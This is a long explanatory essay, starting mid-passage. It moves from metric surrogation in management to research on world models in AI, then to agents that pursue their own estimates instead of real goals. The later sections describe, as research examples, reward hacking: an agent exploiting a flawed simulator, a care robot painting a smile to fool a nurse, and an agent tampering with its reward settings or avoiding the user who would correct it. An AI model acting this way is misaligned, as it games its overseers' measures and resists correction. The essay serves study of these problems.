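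This is an interpretation, and it doesn't explain the employees' behavior very convincingly. An employee who opens an account in a customer's name without asking can hardly think he is building a relationship. Harris and Tayler also mention other explanations, including sales incentives, harsh quotas and a permissive culture. Surrogation is more plausible among managers higher up who read the rising numbers as good news. After the scandal, the bank stopped paying employees to cross-sell, dropped its sales goals and began to use at least a dozen measures. Because it made these changes at about the same time, nobody can tell from its later conduct which one mattered.

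Managers sometimes keep the goal in mind when they use measures. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies in the medical devices industry, where managers had to reconcile competing measures of cost, quality and service while remembering what the measures were for. In an experiment on product innovation, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that a more flexible measurement system reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly. Perhaps managers are less likely to mistake a measure for the goal when they expect to revise it.

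### Value capture

In his 2020 book on games, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes four stages by which people's values change, a process he calls *value capture*. The example of a man with a step counter can illustrate them.

1. His values are rich and subtle. He wants to be healthy, which for him includes sleeping well and being able to play with his children.
2. He meets a simplified version of them, often with a number attached. The counter tells him to take 10,000 steps a day.
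3. The simplified version takes over in his reasoning and motivation. He paces round the kitchen at eleven at night to reach 10,000, and feels that a day of swimming was wasted.
4. His life gets worse.

Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody's values change. The London officers made the crime figures unreliable without coming to care about the figures for their own sake. The man with the step counter may be in the opposite position, because what he wants has changed even though his counter can still count steps correctly and the steps can still be good for him.

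Value capture also differs from the mistake that Kahneman and Frederick describe. A hotel manager whose values have changed has no mistake to correct, like the head teacher who wanted the exam scores themselves. The experiments on surrogation mostly record decisions, so it is hard to tell from them whether people mistook the measure for the thing measured or came to want the measure itself.

Nguyen uses games to explain why measures are attractive. In ordinary life we have many values that are hard to compare, while in a game we know exactly what counts as winning. He calls this "value clarity" and thinks measures such as citation rates can bring it into work where nobody meant to create a game. Researchers may then redefine success as citations because citations are much easier to compare than good ideas.

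The fourth stage makes value capture harmful by definition, which leaves open how often people who go through the first three stages end up worse off. For example, a man who never exercised when his idea of health was rich and subtle may be better off with a crude one that gets him to exercise.

### Misplaced concreteness

Philosophers had an older name for the general error, *reification*, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing. Alfred North Whitehead called it the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). His example was the idea that a piece of matter is located at one place and time, without reference to any others. He thought physicists had reached this idea by abstraction and then mistaken it for a description of concrete reality. William James had complained in 1909 of a similar habit, in which we pick out one feature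 of a situation, name the situation after it, and act as if the other features were gone.

In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Stephen Jay Gould made the same charge against intelligence testing. He argued that a single test score doesn't show that there is a single thing in the head for the test to measure. Unlike surrogation, this mistake doesn't require forgetting that the score is only a measure. A psychologist may be careful about the errors in an IQ score and still be wrong to assume that it measures something definite. Whether it does is a question about the test's construct validity.

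### What substitution is good for

Nobody could run a large organisation if every decision required thinking about its ultimate purpose. Nguyen points out that an administrator who wants to compare offices in Tokyo and Los Angeles needs the same kind of number from both. Harris and Tayler warn that because measures are crucial for coordinating what people do, a bad one does more damage. David Manheim, in essays that The Inexact Sciences quotes, says that measurement replaces intuition, which is often wrong, and trust, which is often misplaced.

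Some abstractions become real because people treat them as real. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the examples of national borders and round numbers in stock prices. If enough traders expect a share to stop falling at $100, it may well stop there. A guest survey can become important in the same way once travellers choose hotels by their survey scores.

Executives sometimes want their staff to treat a measure as the thing measured. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 managers and found that senior ones designed dashboards to make those below them concentrate on the measures. Operational managers who thought the measures fitted the strategy also rated their own performance as better. These self-ratings are weak evidence that concentrating on the measures helps, but the idea is sensible. A night porter who treats "answer the phone within three rings" as the whole of good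 service probably does little harm, provided somebody else checks that the rule still serves the guests.

### When does it cost more than it saves?

Suppose a hotel manager makes a hundred decisions a month. Judging each by its likely effect on the survey score takes her five minutes, while thinking through what guests would want takes thirty. If the shortcut leads to ten extra mistakes, it saves 2,500 minutes, or a little over four hours per mistake. The shortcut is worth it if a typical mistake does less harm than losing four hours of her time, but not if it loses the hotel a regular guest. She will make more mistakes if she starts to maximise the score, because she will then neglect whatever the survey leaves out.

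The experiments on surrogation don't supply these figures because they compare people who surrogate more with people who surrogate less, and seldom test how either group would have managed without the measure. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) examines whether some businesses would be better off not surveying customers at all. The question arises because customers can't judge everything that matters to them. For example, they know whether a mechanic was polite but often can't tell whether the repair was necessary.

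A hotel chain could test this by surveying guests at every hotel without tying managers' pay to the results, so that managers had little reason to game them. It would randomly assign managers to never see the scores, to see them every month, or to see them and also explain their main decisions in writing, as in Bentley's experiment. After two years the chain would count how many guests had come back and how many hours managers had spent writing. If more guests returned to the hotels where managers wrote explanations than to those where they only saw the scores, and the extra business was worth more than the time spent writing, then surrogation had probably been costing the chain more than it saved. If the managers who never saw the scores did best, the chain should stop showing scores to managers.

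## Do capable systems contain a faithful model of their world?

A hotel manager who never sees a survey score can still run a good hotel if she can predict how guests will react when she moves breakfast or raises the price of a room. AI researchers would say she has a *world model*, an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. People use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to robot controllers. Zhu (2026) adds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Some theorists have tried to prove that any system that acts well enough must contain such a model, and other researchers have looked for one inside trained networks.

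### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these proofs is in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy.

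Suppose a caretaker can see the weather and has three heating settings, which lead to these indoor temperatures:

| Weather | Off | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Mild | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Warm | 20 | 25 | 30 |

1. If cold days sometimes end at 15 degrees and sometimes at 20, the caretaker can make the temperature more predictable by always aiming for whichever of the two is more common overall.
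2. So the best regulator produces a single temperature for each kind of weather.
3. If two settings had the same effect, choosing between them at random would be a needless complication. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a fixed rule, with one setting for each kind of weather.

A caretaker keeps a flat at 20 degrees by setting the heating to high when it is cold outside, low when it is mild and off when it is warm. Conant and Ashby count a rule like this as a model of the system.

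In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth complains that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. People usually make a model to work out the values of things they can't observe, but the caretaker just looks out of the window and turns a dial. And if the flat were so well insulated that the low setting always gave 20 degrees, the simplest good rule would be "always low", and nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Another critic, in *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, finds the theorem correct but trivial. The theorem also judges a regulator by how predictable the outcome is, whether or not the outcome is any good, so a caretaker who could hold the flat at exactly 3 degrees would count as perfect.

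Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding an information bottleneck. The regulator first receives data about the system and has to compress them into a limited memory. It receives its goal only afterwards, and must then act on what it has stored. Suppose a caretaker watches a boiler for a week and leaves a note for the night porter. If the porter only has to decide whether to open a valve, the caretaker can just write "open it". If the porter might get any of a hundred instructions, the note has to contain everything the caretaker has learned about the boiler that could affect any of them. When the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best action in every case must hold the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data.

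That is much closer to what people mean by a model. It is also a version of sufficiency. A count of heads is enough to estimate a coin's bias, but the more questions people may need a stand-in to answer, the less it can leave out. But the result covers only regulators that are both optimal and as economical as possible, and few real systems meet either condition.

Machines like Watt's governor have long seemed to be counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem because they regulate well with no obvious internal model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This supports Conant and Ashby's idea only under a weak definition of a model, since the observer supplies the interpretation and the beliefs may be trivial for a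 simple machine.

### Working out a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities.

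A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. This requirement is called a regret bound.

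Suppose a robot can press the button of a faulty vending machine, which drops a can with probability p on each press. We want to find p by watching the robot, without touching the machine. We tell the robot to press the button ten times and aim for either at most r cans or more than r. Before pressing, it must raise its left arm if it is aiming for at most r cans, or its right arm if it is aiming for more.

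If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two cans is about 38%, and the chance of at most three is about 65%. A perfect robot therefore raises its right arm when r is 2 and its left arm when r is 3. From this switch we can infer only that p is near 0.3, because the robot would switch at the same point if p were 0.34. With a thousand presses instead of ten, we could distinguish 0.3 from 0.34.

The robot has to commit before it first presses the button. Brooks's advice to keep looking at the world instead of modelling it doesn't help, because the robot can't see how often a button will work.

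An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ we get from its choices is still close to the true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 10,001 is at most about 0.02. So if an agent often fails at very long tasks but sometimes succeeds, its choices must still encode fairly accurate probabilities.

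The bound is weaker for rare events. For P = 0.001, a failure rate of 10% and depth 101, the error can be nearly 0.005, or five times the true probability. The agent might then make the same choices as an agent for which the event never happens.

At depth 1, the denominator is zero and the formula places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues show that a better proof could not fix this. If an agent's goals concern only the next state, nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. For instance, a robot trying to get a can on its next press only has to press the better of two buttons. It will press the same one whether the buttons work 90% and 20% of the time or 30% and 20%.

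They tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see

Real agents often choose at random, and few can see everything in their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The proof for random agents requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always gets at least half the best possible success rate on an either-or goal, and nobody can learn anything from its choice. With a failure rate below one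 half, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original theorem needs agents that can handle goals like "at most three cans in ten presses", which covers 176 different sequences of results. We could instead let a robot choose between two goals, getting a can from one press or getting no cans from s presses. If p is 0.3, the chance of getting no cans is about 0.34 for three presses and 0.24 for four, so a perfect robot prefers the second goal when s is 3 and the first when s is 4. From these two choices alone, we can infer that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

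The result for agents that can't see everything is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In Cifuentes's proof, the best strategy after the first action is to wander at random, and the agent may achieve its goal without ever finding out. It must still already have the correct probabilities to choose the right first action. The result depends on the goals referring to the real states of the environment. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without any information about the states behind its observations. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to hurry, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

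Richens and colleagues claim only that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's choices. The agent may not use them to plan, and the proof does not show where, if anywhere, they are stored inside it. Researchers have had to examine the internals of trained networks to find out whether they contain models and use them.

### Othello-GPT

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from lists of moves in 20 million randomly generated games. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board. After training, only about one in 10,000 of the network's top predictions was illegal.

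To look for the board inside the network, Li's team trained probes to predict from its internal activity whether a given square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for probes trained on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows only that the information is there, so the researchers also edited the network's activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then checked which moves the network predicted. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the edit and about 0.1 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have memorised.

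Linear probes, the simplest kind, misclassified at least a fifth of the squares in this study. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes work very well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The information had been there in a simple form, but the first probes had been trained on the wrong categories.

### The taxi map

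Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has a model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, is wrong only when it picks a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

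Two stricter tests compare the continuations the network allows after two sequences of moves. If both sequences lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after each. If they lead to different positions and a continuation is legal from only one, the network should allow it only from that one, even if the continuation is many moves long. The random program fails the second test every time.

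To apply the tests, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, which their data represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride was written as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from slightly altered shortest routes and some from random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and they usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also performed much worse when detours forced them off their routes. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true map.

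Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection. For 99.6% of the intersections they tested, these patterns correctly identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. When they replaced the pattern for one intersection with that of another next to the destination, the network usually made the turn that would have been right from the new intersection. This worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections. Probes also predicted with 89% accuracy which intersection a turn would lead to.

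Beckmann and colleagues found that impossible streets can appear even if the network's map is good, because the network sometimes confuses the current intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the network then predicts a turn that is legal there instead. The signal weakens most on long rides, when the destination is far away. Rides in the training data started nine moves from their destination, while those in the reconstruction test typically started 32 moves away.

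Most of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. If the network confuses two crossroads where a taxi can turn in the same four directions, its next turn will still be legal. It can then use its record of recent positions to recover its location.

Beckmann and colleagues also looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. On 94 of these pairs, the network had failed the test of allowing the same continuations after both routes. Yet in every pair, the network's activity correctly showed the same intersection after both routes. The failures came later, as the continuations led the network into unfamiliar situations. So a failure on this test doesn't show that the network represented one intersection as two.

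To check their explanation, they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move:

| | Original network | With the correct position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detoured rides that reached their destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Score for allowing the same continuations | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This is good evidence that losing its place was a large part of the problem, though more than a quarter of the detoured rides still failed.

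The rebuttal also doesn't apply to all the networks in the original study. Beckmann and colleagues tested networks that had learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes. Their activity reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections, and almost none of their detoured rides succeeded. Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about these networks. A network trained with a newer method, which also has it predict its own next internal state, represented the streets most accurately, but 21% of its detoured rides still failed.

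### Kepler and Newton

A network could have a good model of its world and still fail to apply it to anything new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike with an ordinary probe, they trained the network itself on new tasks and examined how it generalised from a few examples.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the transformer on a small sample of labelled games and then had it label others. If the transformer generalises by board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. It scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, compared with 0.71 for a network with no earlier training on Othello. On a second measure, whether it gives different boards different labels, the transformer scored 0.62 and the other network 0.84. The transformer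 was especially likely to give two boards the same label if they had the same legal moves.

This is consistent with Li's experiment. His edits showed that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board affects its move predictions, the task it was trained on. The newer experiment shows that similar networks need not rely on their board representation when they learn something else.

In the paper's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces, they got a different one for each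 sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A model with direct access to the planets' masses and positions learned the correct law from the same kind of data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to how the network was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for the gravitational force, as in Newton's account, and for the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's.

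| Past positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that could use 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, but its activity matched Newton's account less well. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network could handle situations unlike its training data.

The experiment is a weaker reply than it may appear. It had one planet, a fixed sun and a constant strength of gravity, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which the network receives as an input. The information needed to calculate the force was therefore available in both networks, and the probes measured how directly someone could read the force off. A network that sees only two positions also has little choice. If x₀ and x₁ are the last two positions, Δt the time between them and a the acceleration,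 the next position is approximately

x₂ = 2x₁ − x₀ + a(Δt)².

To predict *x*₂ accurately, the network more or less has to calculate *a*. Liu and colleagues have shown that a generic transformer can represent a force when its task requires one. They did not test whether the transformer would use the force in a new task, which is the test the original network failed.

### Having a map and using it

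These experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they test for different things. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several descriptions of the world can be read from a network's activity, a probe can't show which one the network uses. Edits like Li's and Beckmann's can show this, but only for the task in which researchers make them.

Tests of behaviour can also underestimate what a system has learned. Richens and colleagues warn that their procedure may do this if an agent is bad at planning, and that looking inside the agent might then reveal more. The taxi network trained on random walks fits this description, because it has a good map but doesn't reliably track its position on it. Beckmann and colleagues also found a separate "goal compass", a pattern that indicates the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but seldom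 reached distant destinations. They therefore suggest studying how well a network does each of these jobs instead of asking whether it has a world model.

How much of the world a system has to model also depends on the range of its tasks. A network that only has to predict shortest routes can do so quite well without an accurate map, but forcing it to take a detour reveals that its map is inaccurate. This agrees with the general-agents theorem, which guarantees accurate probabilities only for agents that can pursue a wide enough range of goals. Random walks may have led to a better map because they include streets that no shortest route would use.

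### When networks agree with each other

In most domains, nobody has a true model of the world to compare with a network's, so some researchers have looked instead at whether different networks form similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or from text.

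"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared networks by looking at which items each one represents as similar. For example, it gave a vision network a set of photographs and a language network the captions, then counted how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Better language models matched vision networks more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper leaves open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak one.

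Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common measures of similarity between networks increase with network size, even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, although the same items were still neighbours in different networks.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the networks were right. Two thermometers with the same fault can agree on the wrong temperature. Networks trained on photographs and captions from the internet can also share errors, because they learn from the same people's choices about what to photograph and describe. If most people who write about lemmings believe that the animals throw themselves off cliffs, language models from rival companies will probably agree that they do. Agreement is better evidence when the networks learn from sources that are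 unlikely to share an error, such as satellite measurements and written travel reports. Agreement between vision and language networks is some evidence for this reason, but people wrote the captions while looking at the photographs, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

### Planning inside a flawed model

A model that makes small errors about ordinary situations may make large ones about the situations that a planner seeks out. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated this in 2018. They trained a network to simulate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to survive for as long as possible. They could adjust how random the simulation was. They then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation and moved it to the real game.

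| Randomness | Average survival in the simulation (time steps) | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the least random simulation, the agent survived for almost the maximum of 2,100 steps. In the real game, it did slightly worse than a player moving at random, who lasted 210 steps. The agent had found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever forming a fireball, but this did not work on the monsters in the real game. Adding randomness to the simulation made the trick unreliable, so the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the simulation too hard to learn from.

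Language models can exploit a reward model's errors in the same way. Part of the cause is the selection that misled the admissions officer, since a planner that picks the best-looking plan tends to pick one that its model overrates. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent went further by moving in ways that were rare in or absent from the simulation's training data.

Later researchers have tried to train models specifically for planning. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Arjun Parthasarathy and colleagues observe that a model usually learns to predict the next state, but a planner uses it to search for a series of actions. They added artificial training data to narrow this gap. A fast planning method then matched or beat a slower standard one in a tenth of the time.

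Richens and colleagues hope people can extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Their theorem supports this for common events, and the extracted model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. But safety checks often concern rare events. If a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, the extracted model may put the chance at zero, and a planner that uses the model to choose among many plans will not penalize those whose risks the model omits.

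## Can an agent pursue the thing itself and not its own estimate of it?

A mother whose son is abroad hopes that he is safe, not merely that she will believe he is. But she has to decide what to do using her beliefs about him, just as a planner has to use its model. So it may seem that an agent can aim only at its own estimates.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. He asks whether you should plug in for life, expects people to refuse, and concludes that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. Some philosophers answer that people may just prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, many chose to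 stay.

Nozick's reason for refusing is coherent, however many people share it. A novelist who refuses knows that once inside, she would be sure she was writing a great novel. She gives that certainty no weight because she believes now that there would be no novel.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe an artificial agent with a similar choice. Its "delusion box" lets it replace its observations with anything it likes. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard sets out Ring and Orseau's argument that an agent rewarded through its observations will use the box. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent can earn an average of r without the box, and it thinks the box exists with probability p. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box always delivers a reward of 1. Not using it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.8, the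 agent prefers the box once p is above about 0.83, and it can become more certain that the box exists by exploring.

### Judging the future by present beliefs

The standard way to make an agent pursue the thing itself is to have it score each action by what its current model predicts about the real quantity, and ignore what it or anyone else will later believe about that quantity.

Suppose a care robot looks after Ruth, who is happy with probability 0.5. Helping her in the garden would raise this probability to 0.7. The robot could instead paint a smile on her face, which would leave the probability unchanged. A nurse who looks in later will know about any gardening but won't suspect paint. In the nurse's experience, people smile 95% of the time when they are happy and 5% of the time when they aren't, so a painted smile would raise her estimate of the probability that Ruth is happy from 0.5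 to 0.95.

| Action | Chance that Ruth is happy | Nurse's later estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Help in the garden | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Paint a smile | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Let H be 1 if Ruth is happy and 0 if she isn't, and let Q be the nurse's later estimate of H. A robot that picks the action a with the highest E[H | a] helps Ruth, and one that picks the action with the highest E[Q | a] paints her. Both robots calculate these expectations with the same model. So an agent that can only act through a model can still pursue Ruth's happiness rather than an estimate of it, though it may be mistaken about what will make her happy.

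The two robots would behave alike if the nurse knew about the paint. A painted smile is there whether or not Ruth is happy, so it would give the nurse no information and she would stay at 0.5. In general, when a later observer shares the robot's model, knows what it did and interprets the evidence correctly,

E[ E[H | a, evidence] | a ] = E[H | a].

The robot therefore gains from painting only when the later estimate leaves out something the robot knows now. The nurse's estimate does, and so would an estimate made by a program that reads a camera, or by the robot itself if it could erase its memory of the paint.

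### Hibbard's model-based utility

In Hibbard's version of the repair, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then calculates utility from the states of that model. The history has to include the agent's own actions, or the model couldn't account for the paint. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and so judges that they are reasonably happy.

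One of Hibbard's two examples is a world with three switches. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it matches the third, which always has the value that one of the visible switches had a step earlier. An agent that keeps watching can match it every time. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but its model predicts that it would then lose track of the third switch, because one of the switches breaks its usual pattern 1% of the time. Hibbard proves that an agent with this model does not overwrite its observations.

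Hibbard's example favours his conclusion because the agent can score only by knowing something. He concedes that if the world were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer value observing it. Such an agent would also have no reason to deceive itself. Hibbard acknowledges too that he offers examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that some utility functions over states of the world directly assign high utility to self-delusion. The number on a robot's reward display is as much a part of the world as Ruth's mood. If the robot's utility depends on that number, it will tamper with the display even if its model is flawless, and it will be pursuing the real number, not an estimate of it. Hibbard replied that the functions he had in mind were different in spirit. He is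 probably right, but the objection shows that the repair makes an agent pursue whatever quantity its utility depends on, including a bad one.

The repair also depends on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying to dry his hair. Similarly, if the robot's model wrongly predicted that a painted smile would cheer Ruth up, the robot would paint one on her, intending to help.

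### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out the assumptions that such repairs need. It distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

In their example of the other kind, an agent moves around a grid and is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. By mistake, its reward function at first rewards rocks instead. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change the settings itself. Its behaviour depends on which rewards it maximises and how it plans.

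| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will actually receive | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Rewards by its current function, foreseeing that a new function would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Rewards by its current function, planning as if that function would stay in charge | Leaves the settings alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |

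The usual agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The repaired agent replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, the function in force at the current time k. This removes the reason to change the settings, but an agent that thinks ahead has a reason to protect a mistaken function, because a later self with a different function would stop collecting rocks. Planning as if the function would never change removes that reason too, but the agent then plans for a future that may not happen.

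For these results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the function's later settings. If other people could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes, they also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction.

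Calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed, is meant to stop the agent from tampering with the input. The program that does this has to interpret the beliefs correctly. One model might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so a program written for one would reward the opposite behaviour in the other. If the program misreads some beliefs, the agent may be able to earn rewards by getting into those belief states. Someone therefore has to know which part of the model is about diamonds, or about Ruth's happiness.

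### The pointers problem

John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that pursuing the thing itself is harder than it looks. People care about trees, cars and each other's happiness, which are latent variables that they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the true values of these variables, which they may never learn. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily. An AI that only convinced her of this would not have given her what she wants.

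Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI shouldn't merely make her believe they are, and it can't make them happy if there are none. Her values refer to a variable in her model of the world, and nothing outside the model corresponds to it. Wentworth's problem is which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in hers, and what "correspond" means. Theories of reference try to answer a similar question, but an engineer needs an answer precise enough to build into a machine.

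Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. The person ranks a world low when he notices a mass grave in a news photograph, but he misses most massacres because the pictures don't show them. The AI may then learn that he wants massacres kept out of the news. Asking him to rank the AI's actions instead works only if he can predict their consequences, and his model of the world may have no way to represent them. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

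If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it inherits all the mistakes in that model. But a better model may not include the things the person values.

A natural response is that few of our values depend on ghosts. Someone who stops believing in them can still protect her family, though she may stop lighting incense. Abram Demski, whose earlier work Wentworth credits for the name of the problem, gives a harder case. Suppose a person's ideas of honesty, diligence and not killing relatives all rest on what the ghosts of her ancestors want. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she would no doubt come to believe something else, but she has no reason now to trust those new beliefs. She would want to think carefully first, so an AI that only predicted her reaction would not have found out what she values.

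Demski also gives the less exotic example of depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and fatigue, while many psychologists think that these symptoms reinforce each other with no single cause behind them. An AI might have an excellent model of the symptoms and no variable for depression. The statistician Brian Everitt, quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), held that latent variables never contain anything beyond the observed variables and what a model specifies. On his view, the AI isn't missing a fact, but it still has to work out which changes in the symptoms would count as curing depression.

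Demski suggests that an AI should use models that people would trust to track what they care about. Someone with a vague idea of depression can reasonably trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of it over their own. This approach handles the depression example better than a word-for-word translation would, but an AI might also win that person's trust just by being persuasive.

### Ontological crises

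The same difficulty arises when an agent improves its own model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious how to apply the goal.

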